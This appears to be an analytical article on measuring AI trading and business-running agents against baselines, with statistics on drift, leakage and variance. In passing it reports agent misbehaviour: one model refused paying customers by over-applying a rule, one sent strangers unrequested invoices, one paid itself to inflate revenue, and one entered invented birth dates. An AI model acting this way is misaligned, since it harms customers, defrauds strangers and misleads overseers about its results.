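An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile of its random versions on average. The mean percentile over the 91 runs was 54. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while four or five would be expected at each end by chance. When Wang replaced the stocks in whole portfolios instead of single decisions, the mean percentile was 48.

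The agents' sales support the same conclusion. Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of the S&P 500 fund, and the stocks they had sold were 0.94% ahead. Both leads mostly reflect the strength of the 56-stock list, and choosing what to buy and sell added almost nothing.

All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock when its headlines were positive, but the benchmark's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with how stocks did over the next five days. Wang then reran two of the models without headlines, and again with each company's headlines attached to a different company. Removing the headlines lowered the average return by 0.3 points, and mixing them up lowered it by 2.2 points. The intervals for both changes include zero, so there is no sign that reading the news helped.

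The agents were better at following instructions. In one experiment, a prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or bad. The share it held in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. The rule did not improve its choice of stocks, but a developer who added such a rule before a bad year could report much better results.

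### Contests with real prices

In a live contest, a model can't rely on memorized outcomes because future prices aren't in its training data. But the organizers often publish only a ranking by profit, which includes gains and losses from market drift.

In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the lab Nof1, six models each got $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the contest ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Qwen3 Max made a profit of about $2,230 and DeepSeek made $489. The other four lost heavily and would have done better holding cash. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at $6,267, while ForkLog puts it at $5,874.

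Neither outlet reports what an investor would have earned by holding the six coins, and that figure alone would not be enough to calculate a model's alpha. The models could borrow to enlarge their bets and could also bet on falling prices, so one might have had several times the market's exposure and another negative exposure. To estimate alpha, an evaluator would need to regress each account's daily returns on the market's.

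Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, instead compared the models with simulated traders who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Around October 27, when Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random traders had done as well as the best model. If six independent traders each have a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The best model's gain was therefore weak evidence of skill. The gains mostly disappeared within a week, and Ross judged that none of the final results were better than random trading.

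Nof1's next contest, Season 1.5, moved to technology stocks in November 2025, with a total stake of $320,000 according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only Grok 4.20 made money, and Aigazine puts its return at 12.1% over two weeks. Again, neither account compares the models' returns with the return from holding the same stocks. One winner after two weeks could easily be luck, and falling technology shares may explain some of the others' losses.

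*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) was a larger test, with 21 models over 50 trading days from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The models divided a simulated portfolio among 15 well-known American stocks and cash, using live prices and news. All 21 made money, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. A rising market is the first explanation to check, but the results table gives no return for an index or for the 15 stocks held in equal amounts. The same models also bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, and 17 of them lost money.

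Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were only guessing by recalculating the returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from several days earlier. This is a clever baseline because an agent and its delayed copy have much the same average exposures. In the stock market, a two-day delay barely changed returns, raising them by 0.03%. Longer delays lowered them, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the agents respond to the market. But the formula, as printed, also removes 2k days from the comparison for a delay of k days, so a 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 days. In a rising market, the delayed copy would earn less just because it was invested for fewer days.

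Some live tests include a passive baseline. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran agents for two months on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. They highlight a GPT-4.1 agent that traded Tesla shares and beat a buy-and-hold investor on return per unit of risk. The agent earned 40.8%, less than the 46.9% from holding Tesla, but its returns were about 16% less variable. An investor with 84% of the money in Tesla and the rest in cash would have taken the same risk and earned roughly 38%. The agent's advantage over that passive mix is therefore 2 or 3 percentage points, based on two months of trading a single stock.

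*Agentic Trader*, a test by HKU Business School in Hong Kong, had AI models trade mainly currencies. The school's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), reports that over six weeks of live trading from April 2026, ten models' results ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss. It gives no passive baseline. Choosing one is harder for currencies than for shares, because a currency rises only against another currency and there is no overall market to hold. But the agents could also trade precious metals and the S&P index, which a passive investor could have bought.

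### Profits from knowing the future

A factor regression removes the market's movement from an agent's returns, but not the advantage of information the agent should not have had. If a backtest lets an agent use tomorrow's news in today's decision, the extra profit won't be related to any factor, so it will show up as alpha.

Backtests often leak future news to an agent by matching news to prices by date. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 4:00 p.m., it announces excellent profits at 4:05, and the shares open the next morning at $105. The backtest pairs the announcement with the $100 close, so the agent reads the news, buys at $100 and earns 5%, even though the first price after the news was $105.

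Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and bets against the stock after bad news. On the 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when headlines were released at the minute of publication and trades were made at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, on which the rule seemed to earn 1.03% each, a return that would look like remarkable skill over hundreds of trades in a year.

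A model's memory can have the same effect, even if every headline is timestamped correctly. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, giving it only names and dates. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

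Agents don't always use what they remember. In *rta-bench-1*, real names raised returns by 1.3 points on average, but mainly because the agents put more money into stocks. The real names did not lead to more significant alphas.

In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) had agents decide whether to buy before 598 earnings announcements, once with the company's name and dates and once without. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash did 0.30 points better per announcement with the name and dates when the announcement came before the model's training cutoff, but 0.22 points worse when it came after.

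Comparing the two gaps is much like difference-in-differences. The disguised run accounts for whether a period was good for buying before announcements, and the later period shows how much the name helps when the model can't know the outcome. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 0.52 points attributed to memory, though the second gap is so uncertain that it could be zero. This was also the strongest case, since the named and disguised runs never differed by more than 0.07 points for the three other models that Wang compared this way.

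In a separate memory test, GPT-5.6 Luna received only the company's stock symbol and the dates. It correctly predicted the direction of the share price for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The first figure is well above chance, but with only 137 later announcements, the drop could be luck.

Like leaks, omitting costs or choosing a favorable test period can create a false profit. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, surveyed 14 trading systems and found none that met all five of their minimum standards, which include testing after the training cutoff and subtracting costs. The reported return from trading Microsoft shares with a system called FinMem was 23%, but it fell to −22% when other researchers included costs and chose a slightly different period.

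Choosing stocks with hindsight also produces false alpha. In the earnings paper, Wang looked at 88 combinations of news type and holding period. Fourteen seemed to predict returns relative to the S&P 500 fund, but only four, about as many as expected by chance, did so relative to the average of the 56 stocks.

### Has any agent shown alpha?

One live study found a large alpha. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a leading language model search the web and rate every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, on each trading day from April 2025. They recorded the ratings as the model made them, so neither its training data nor its search results could have included later returns or news. After adjusting for six factors, the 20 highest-rated stocks earned an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year before compounding. Trading costs would have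 reduced that alpha by less than a tenth.

This is hard to reconcile with Wang's average of −2.3% a year, but the two tests differ in ways that could matter. Chen and Pu's model could search for information on a thousand companies. Wang's agents chose from 56 of the most closely watched companies in the world, saw at most three headlines for each, and ran on small and mid-size models. *KTD-FIN* used stronger models but gave them only prices and volumes, with no text to analyze. Neither benchmark rules out alpha for a stronger model that does its own research, especially in smaller companies, where news may take longer to affect prices.

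There are also reasons to doubt the 46%. The alpha faded quickly when Chen and Pu included stocks beyond the top 20, and the lowest-rated stocks did no worse than the market. A model that is good at evaluating companies should presumably identify some bad ones too. If Chen and Pu chose 20 after comparing results for different numbers of stocks, the reported alpha is too high.

Alpha also depends on which factors the evaluator includes. In the earlier example, the agent earned 15%, with 12 points from the market and 2 from growth stocks. If the evaluator had left out growth and the market exposure had stayed at 0.6, the agent's alpha would have been 3 points instead of 1. Chen and Pu's six factors cover the market and broad styles such as company size and momentum, but not individual industries. If the model's top picks came mostly from one industry that did unusually well in 2025, part of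 that industry's gains would count as alpha.

An evaluator can test whether missing factors explain an agent's alpha by adding factors and seeing whether the alpha shrinks. Wang added three news-based factors to the original four and still found no significant alpha in any of the 91 runs. For Chen and Pu's portfolio, the obvious additions would be industry factors and a comparison with random stocks from the same industries on the same days. Chen and Pu keep publishing new results, so the returns since their paper came out in January 2026 can test a 20-stock rule they chose before then.

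## What do tests with real businesses show about the agents that ran them?

An evaluator of a trading agent can look up what an index fund earned on the same days. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for a new website that sells funeral programs, so evaluators of agents that run real businesses have mostly compared the agents with each other.

### Three models and 15 businesses

For Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The models had to come up with the ideas, build the websites, find customers and deliver what they sold. According to Faisal, each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited sales messages and products that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.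 All 15 businesses launched on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours.

The table adds an account that nobody touches. Spending is revenue plus loss, averaged over each model's five businesses.

| Operator | Sales | Total revenue | Spending per business | Average result per business | Worst and best business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle account | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | −$89 | −$254, −$18 |
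| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | −$203 | −$503, −$95 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | −$256 | −$311, −$130 |

An idle account ranks above all 15 businesses. Compared with doing nothing, all three models made a negative contribution, and Astra won the contest by doing the least, "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", as Andon Labs put it in a passage Faisal quotes. A Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Some of Astra's caution was also a mistake, because it applied the rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly and refused customers who were willing to pay.

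The models rank differently by revenue per dollar spent. Fable earned back 41 cents per dollar, Neon 9 cents and Astra nothing. This suggests Fable was better at selling, though at the same rate of return it would have lost 59 cents of every extra dollar it spent. Some of its spending may have gone on setting up the businesses, which later sales could have repaid, but 77 hours left little time for that.

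Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business with a human in charge. Fable made 11 sales, so it must have had about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at Fable's average of $63 a sale, about $1,640 in revenue, slightly less than the roughly $1,710 it spent. The low conversion rate could therefore explain most of Fable's loss, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. But the 4% comes from other businesses with other products, so it is only a rough guide.

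Some differences between the models had little to do with business sense. Faisal reports that Astra asked people for help 21 times and wouldn't agree to websites' terms for its businesses. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. The scores leave out computing costs, and including them would lower every result except the idle account's.

### What does a shared launch date control for?

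The test began on November 30, which was Cyber Monday, and ended on more ordinary days. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that Americans spent 9.5% more online that Monday than on the same day a year earlier, and more than on any previous day. Discounts on electronics reached 32%, and Adobe expected discounts of only 10% to 15% during December. Business names such as Santa Picked Up and Jolly Take suggest that several of the agents were targeting Christmas shoppers.

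The holiday season didn't obviously help the businesses. Of Fable's $698, $654 came from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programs, which aren't Christmas purchases. Santa Picked Up made four sales, but it and Translated by Tomorrow together brought in only about $44. Cyber Monday may even have hurt the businesses if large retailers bid up the price of advertising. We can't tell whether the season helped or hurt without a launch in a quieter month for comparison.

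All 15 businesses started on the same date, so no model did better by launching in a better week. But their markets still differed. For example, a model that chose Christmas gifts faced different demand from one that chose building permits.

Testing the models on the same date also can't show how they would do in March. If the alternative to running the agent is doing nothing, there is no drift to subtract, because a company that doesn't exist yet earns nothing in any season. The season still affects how much the agent contributes. If an agent's Santa business makes $500 in December, the agent did earn that $500, but it may earn nothing from the same idea in March.

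All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so the most useful missing comparison is the same advertising budget spent without an agent. Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) found in a large field experiment on Facebook and Instagram that advertising significantly raised revenue and purchases, though returns varied between advertisers (*Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*). An agent that did little more than buy advertisements might therefore make some sales. Andon Labs could have given a fixed script the same $1,000, a plain web page for a common product and the advertising platform's default settings, then treated a better result from the agent as evidence of judgment.

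### Did the agent win the app's five new users?

Drift matters more in the first Bottleneck Labs test because the business already existed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the iPhone app GutCheck for 24 hours, during which the app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue. How much of that growth to credit to the agent depends on how many users the app normally gained in a day.

| Usual new users per day | Agent's contribution | Chance of five or more without the agent |
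|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 0% |
| 1 | +4 | 0.4% |
| 3 | +2 | 18% |
| 5 | 0 | 56% |

Five new users would be strong evidence that something unusual had happened if the app usually gained one a day, but unremarkable if it usually gained three. This assumes that users arrive independently of each other. Some of the data needed to estimate the usual rate existed, since one of the agent's first steps was to look up the app's figures for organic acquisition (users who arrive without paid promotion).

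Even an unusually good day wouldn't show that the agent had found people who wanted the app. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and it struggled to set up advertisements with Apple and Meta. It then spent $99.50 on a campaign that gave 50 paid testers an incentive to buy the app. It also sent many emails to people who had tried early versions, and persuaded the founder of a patient forum to post about the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free.

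If all five new users were paid testers, each cost about $20. They would still count toward the agent's contribution when compared with doing nothing, because they wouldn't have come without the agent. Subtracting drift doesn't show whether a user is worth having. To judge that, an owner needs to know where each user came from and whether they were still using the app a month later.

One day is also too short for a test. A computer crash froze the agent for three hours, an eighth of the test, and the forum post might have brought in users after the deadline. The agent's bank balance fell by only $99.50, but the loss in the lab's headline is $447, presumably because that figure includes computing costs.

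### Seven models and no customers

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer, email and a way to take card payments. It told them to make as much money as they could and planned to let them run for 72 hours. Together they started with $2,100 and ended with $1,740.20. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user.

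These businesses were new, so they had no existing customers to create drift. Seven untouched accounts would still have held $2,100, which puts the models' combined contribution at −$359.80. Including roughly $2,800 in computing costs, it was about −$3,160. The test compared seven models but didn't give a human or script the same $300, so it can't show whether anyone could have made money in three days under those conditions.

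Revenue needed checking too. Grok 4.5 paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly excluded. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each for work they hadn't ordered, and Grok sent another $81 worth. The lab stopped both agents and canceled the invoices. If one person had paid a $599 invoice by mistake, Qwen would have been the only model with a profit before computing costs.

Stopping those two agents was clearly right, but it left the models with unequal amounts of time. They also used their time very differently. Muse slept for over 40 hours in a row, and almost every agent slept for most of the test. A sleeping agent is close to the do-nothing baseline, so a ranking by profit can favor it over one that tries to sell something and fails.

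### One café, two verdicts

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with human baristas and an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini, to run it. Within a month, news outlets had drawn opposite conclusions from similar sales. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported revenue of 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in two weeks. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported $5,700 in sales but said that over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget was gone and that the agent was driving the café out of business. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) gave similar figures and said the agent was struggling to make a profit.

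None of these verdicts rests on a comparison with another café. Any café that opens will sell some coffee, so a boom compared with zero is easy to achieve. Two deals also made up over a quarter of the two-week revenue, if the total includes them. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café received the $952 before it had served all the coffees, so early revenue made business look better than it was.

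The $16,000 figure makes Mona's performance look worse than it was. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reports that most of the budget went on one-time setup costs, which a human manager would also have faced. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of the budget and is refundable, most of the $16,000 isn't lost. But Mona did waste some money, including on 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and $106 in delivery fees for ten orders from one supplier within 48 hours. To find out how much Mona's mistakes cost, an evaluator would need a human manager's accounts for a similar new café.

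Sales later fell. Qahwa World put the early crowds at 50 to 80 people a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the agent's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

This doesn't show that Mona became a worse manager, because many early visitors came out of curiosity. In *On Running a Real Business*, the agent running Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco wrote on its 13th day that revenue was growing, but warned that "the novelty brings people in once." The weather may also have mattered, since Mona had arranged outdoor seating, which is of little use in a Swedish November.

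It is hard to say whether customers drawn by the café's novelty count as part of the agent's contribution. A café with a human manager at the same address would have had far fewer reporters and curious customers, so they do count against that baseline. But they came because an AI was in charge, not because it ran the café well, and a hundredth AI café would not attract them. An evaluator interested in management should leave out the opening months or compare the café with one that was new and unusual for some other reason.

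Project Vend, the AI vending machine that Andon Labs set up at Anthropic's headquarters in 2025, also makes it hard to separate the agent's contribution from market conditions. Landymore describes the month-long trial as a disaster in which the agent refused refunds and bought tungsten cubes. An ordinary machine in the same office, stocked by a person during the same month, would have shown how much profit was available.

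### How could the app test be better?

A better version of the app test would include similar apps without the agent. Bottleneck Labs could do the following:

1. Find 24 small apps that don't compete with each other, and sort them into eight groups of three with similar user numbers and recent growth.
2. Draw a start week for each group at random from the next 26 weeks.
3. Draw lots within each group. One app gets the agent and $350, one gets a script that spends $350 on standard advertisements, and one carries on untouched.
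4. Record how each new user found the app.
5. Run the test for 12 weeks, then count how many of the new users are still active four weeks later.

The three apps in a group start in the same week, so they share a season. Different groups start in different weeks, so the overall result doesn't depend on a single event such as Cyber Monday. Spreading the starts over a full year would cover every season, but the developer might replace the model before the results came in.

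Suppose the test produces these averages per app:

| New users by source | Agent | Advertising script | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store searches and word of mouth | 46 | 41 | 40 |
| Advertisements | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Emails and forum posts | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid testers | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 40 |
| Still active four weeks after the test | 52 | 42 | 26 |

A before-after comparison would credit the agent with 100 users. The untouched apps gained 40, so the agent added 60 compared with doing nothing. It added 31 compared with the script, and 15 of those are paid testers. Four weeks later, the agent's lead over the script has shrunk to ten users. An owner who can buy advertisements herself should care most about those ten users and whether they pay.

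The record of where users came from helps to explain the result, but the untouched apps are still needed for comparison. Someone who clicked on an advertisement might have found the app anyway, and someone who arrived through a search might have heard about it from a paid tester. Only the comparison between randomly assigned apps accounts for both possibilities.

The advertising and agent budgets would come to $5,600. Computing could cost much more. The seven-model test spent about $5.60 per agent per hour, averaged over the full 72 hours. At that rate, running eight agents around the clock for 12 weeks would cost about $90,000. Running each agent for one hour a day would cut this to about $3,700. The actual cost would probably be somewhat higher, because the hourly average includes the time when agents were idle, which was much of the test.

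## How much chance remains after the trend is removed?

Removing market drift corrects a bias, an error that pushes an estimate in the same direction however much data the evaluator collects. Chance can still push the estimate up in one test and down in the next, so an agent that contributes nothing can finish well ahead of its baseline and a good agent can finish behind.

Some of the remaining chance comes from the market, and the rest comes from the agent, whose choices vary from run to run. Repeating runs in the same market, as in *Business Arena*, reduces the effect of the agent's randomness but not the effect of chance in the market.

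### Two runs of the same year

In *rta-bench-1*, the replay of American stock markets described earlier, Wang found that two runs of the same model with different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. The seed sets only the codes that replace company names, so every run of a period has the same prices and headlines. Reruns with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, although small changes to the code may explain part of that difference. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 1.5% in one run of 2026 and 16.1% in a rerun with the same seed.

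If returns roughly follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. If six identical models each ran once, the best would then finish about 12 points ahead of the worst on average. Some of Wang's figures are averages of several runs, which should narrow that gap, but the top model of 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only one disguised run. The 8.7 points are therefore weak evidence that the models differ at all.

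More runs would help with the ranking for 2026, since averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation from 4.6 points to 1.5. They would not show whether the ranking holds in other years. GPT-5.6 Luna completed six disguised runs of each period, with these alphas in percent a year:

| Period | Lowest and highest alpha | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −4.0, +11.1 | +3.5 |
| 2022 | −5.7, +3.9 | −3.0 |
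| 2020 | −20.2, −1.5 | −8.4 |

Another hundred runs of 2026 would measure the +3.5 to within about a point. An evaluator might then conclude that the model can pick stocks, even though its habits may only have happened to suit that year.

Write M for the variance that comes from the market and S for the variance that comes from the agent's own choices. With R runs in each of T independent years, the variance of the average is

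M/T + S/(T × R)

Suppose the market contributes a standard deviation of 6 points and the agent's choices contribute 4, so one run of one year has a standard error of √(36 + 16) = 7.2 points. More runs shrink only the second term, which comes from the agent's choices. The table shows how the standard error falls.

| | 1 run per year | 4 runs per year | 16 runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
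| 4 years | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 16 years | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Sixteen runs of the same year reduce the standard error less than adding a single run of a second year, which would bring it down to 5.1. A simulator can generate new markets on demand, but real markets produce only one new year of prices each year.

### How long would it take to detect a good trader?

The split between 6 and 4 points is invented, but the total is realistic. In Wang's runs, which each lasted about a year, the median standard error of alpha was 7.2 points a year. With that standard error, an agent would need an alpha of about 14 points a year to be distinguishable from zero.

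Suppose an agent's true alpha is 5 points a year. If errors shrink with the square root of time, the standard error after T years is 7.2/√T. The alpha reaches twice its standard error when

T = (2 × 7.2 / 5)² = 8.3 years

Even then, bad luck would leave about half of all such agents below the threshold. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a test, and commonly aim for 80%. That requires a true alpha of about 2.8 standard errors:

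T = (2.8 × 7.2 / 5)² = 16.3 years

| Years of trading | Standard error | Chance of detecting an alpha of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 11% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 79% |

No developer will keep one model trading for 16 years, but letting the agent make more bets at once would reduce the noise faster. Wang's agents could hold at most ten stocks, so news about one company could move the whole portfolio. If company-specific luck is the main source of noise, holding 40 stocks would roughly halve the standard error and cut the 16 years to four. But the agent's alpha might shrink too, because its fortieth choice is probably worse than its first.

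### The same agent, seven scores

An agent's own randomness can change its score even when no market is involved. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran a financial research agent seven times without changing anything. In each run, the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 18 questions about companies, and a language model graded the answers against 149 criteria. The answers met between 105 and 123 of the criteria, or 70% to 83%, depending on the run.

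The totals understate the variation between runs. The total rose by only three between the third and fourth runs, but 21 criteria switched between pass and fail. The grader voted three times on each criterion and its votes disagreed in only 12 of 1,043 cases, so it was not the main cause of these switches.

Costs also varied, falling 17% from the first run to the second. A developer who had edited the agent's instructions between those runs could easily have credited the edit with the saving.

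### Why can a million customers be too few?

Sales vary widely from one customer to the next because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Lewis and Rao analyzed 25 randomized advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013). The median campaign reached over a million people. In a typical retail experiment, the average person spent $7 over the period, with a standard deviation of $75.

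Such a campaign cost $0.14 per person. With a profit margin of 50% on sales, it had to raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return. If a million people see the ads and another million don't, the standard error of the difference is

$75 × √(2 / 1,000,000) = $0.106

The $0.35 effect is 3.3 times the standard error, so the experiment would probably detect it. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error rises to $0.335, and the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time.

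This only shows whether the ads had any effect. The advertiser needs a much more precise estimate to find out whether they paid for themselves. The median standard error of the return on investment was 26 percentage points, so an estimated return of 25% would have a 95% confidence interval from about −26% to +76%. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that an informative experiment often requires more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

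The same calculation applies to an AI agent that runs a shop, but with far fewer customers. Suppose a shop has 20,000 visitors, half of them randomly assigned to the agent, and the standard deviation of spending is again about ten times the average. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then 14% of average sales, so a 5% improvement would be too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1.25 million visitors. Lewis and Rao caution that the ratio of standard deviation to average may be different for small firms, and a shop whose customers all spend similar amounts would need fewer visitors.

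### Using what customers did before

Part of the noise is predictable. Someone who spent heavily last month will probably spend heavily this month, whether or not an agent is involved. CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data", removes that part. For each customer, write Y for spending during the test, X for spending before it, and X̄ for the average of X over everyone in the test. The adjusted outcome is

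Y_adjusted = Y − θ(X − X̄), where θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

The evaluator then compares the two groups' adjusted averages. Suppose the agent's customers spent $52 on average and the others $50, but the agent's customers had also spent more the month before, $41 compared with $40. If θ is 0.8, the agent's estimated contribution is $2 − 0.8 × $1 = $1.20 per customer.

The adjustment adds no bias because the agent can't have affected spending before it started, and random assignment balances the two groups' earlier spending on average. With θ set to 1, the adjustment is difference-in-differences. Using the θ that removes the most noise instead multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance.

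Deng, Xu and colleagues report in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* that adjusting for pre-experiment data cut variance by about 50% on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which let them run tests with half as many users. Microsoft's experimentation team now describes the technique as an industry standard.

CUPED needs only a record of the same customers, shops or regions from before the test, and no knowledge of how the market works. It therefore does nothing for first-time visitors or a newly founded company. It also may not be enough where purchases are rare. Lewis and Rao adjusted for past sales where they could, and their median standard error was still 26 points.

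### Subtracting the luck of the cards

In poker, a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one for days. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico. The program lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Their method estimates how much each piece of luck was worth and subtracts it. If u is the estimated value of the game after a chance event, the correction is

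(average of u over everything that could have happened) − (u for what did happen)

Suppose a simulated shop has a 20% chance of receiving a bulk order. The evaluator estimates that the shop will earn $10,000 with the order and $5,000 without it, for an average of $6,000. If the order comes, the correction is −$4,000, and if it doesn't, the correction is +$1,000. Over many runs, the corrections average 0.2 × (−$4,000) + 0.8 × $1,000 = $0.

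The corrections would still average zero if the $10,000 and $5,000 estimates were badly wrong, so poor estimates don't bias the result, though they remove less noise and can even add some. Wrong probabilities do bias it. If the true chance of the order were 30%, the corrections would average −$500 and the agent would look worse than it was.

The agent still gets credit for improving its chances. If its advertising raises the probability of the bulk order from 20% to 40%, the average value before the draw rises from $6,000 to $7,000, and the corrected score includes the extra $1,000.

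AIVAT applies similar corrections to the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also averages over the private cards that player could have held. Burch and colleagues tested it on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation per hand fell by about 69%, from 25.96 chips to 8.10. Because the number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, an evaluator could reach the same precision with about a tenth as many hands. An older method that corrected only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

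The gain depends on how good the value estimates are. In a much smaller poker game with nearly perfect estimates, AIVAT removed over 99% of the standard deviation. When one player switched to calling and raising at random, which the estimates did not account for, AIVAT removed 48% to 75%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT was even more effective for the poker agent DeepStack than in the hold'em test. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that researchers also used it to evaluate Pluribus, a program that played against five people at once.

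To correct a business agent's results for chance, the evaluator needs the exact probability of each chance event, which is available in a simulator's code but not in a real market. Correcting for chance in the agent's own choices is harder, because it requires the probability of every action the agent might have taken, and a language model can express one action in countless ways. Without that correction, the evaluator of a simulated shop can still correct for chance in customers, suppliers and weather.

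### Leaving out what the agent can't affect

Another approach removes the part of the score that would be the same whatever the agent did. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to train agents faster. Their main example is a program that adjusts settings in a mobile phone network to reduce the share of users with slow connections. That share depends heavily on how many people use the network, which the program doesn't control.

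They write the reward as a sum:

reward = U(x) + C(e, x, a)

Here x stands for conditions the agent can't affect, e for conditions it can, and a for its action. U is the uncontrollable part of the reward and C is the rest. Because no action changes U, the policy that maximizes C also maximizes total reward. In practice, Dietterich and colleagues predict the reward from x and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted reward.

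In a simulation based on five days of data from 105 network cells, a program that learned from the remaining reward reached its final performance in 165 steps. A program that learned from the full reward had made 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

Removing U doesn't always reduce the noise. It does so only if

Var(U) > −2 Cov(U, C)

Suppose an agent is most useful on slow days, when it wins back customers who would otherwise have stayed at home. The market's contribution (U) and the agent's contribution (C) then tend to offset each other. If Var(U) is 4, Var(C) is 9 and their covariance is −3, the variance of the total is 4 + 9 + 2(−3) = 7. Removing U would raise the variance to 9, because only C would remain.

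The evaluator has to know which conditions the agent can't affect. It can't affect rainfall, but it can affect the number of visitors if it buys advertising. The market's effect and the agent's effect also have to add up to the reward. In sales they often multiply instead, because a better product page earns more on a busy day. And if the agent always advertises in December, a prediction based on the month will include part of the agent's contribution. Fitting the prediction to data from before the agent started avoids this last problem.

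### The best of many agents

Every method so far assumes that the evaluator chose the agent before seeing its results. A leaderboard violates this assumption by drawing attention to whichever agent finished first. Suppose that no agent has any skill, that each agent's alpha has a standard error of 7.2 points, and that luck is independent across agents.

| Agents tried | Average alpha of the best one | Chance that at least one looks significantly good |
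|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 6 | +9 points | 14% |
| 20 | +13 points | 40% |
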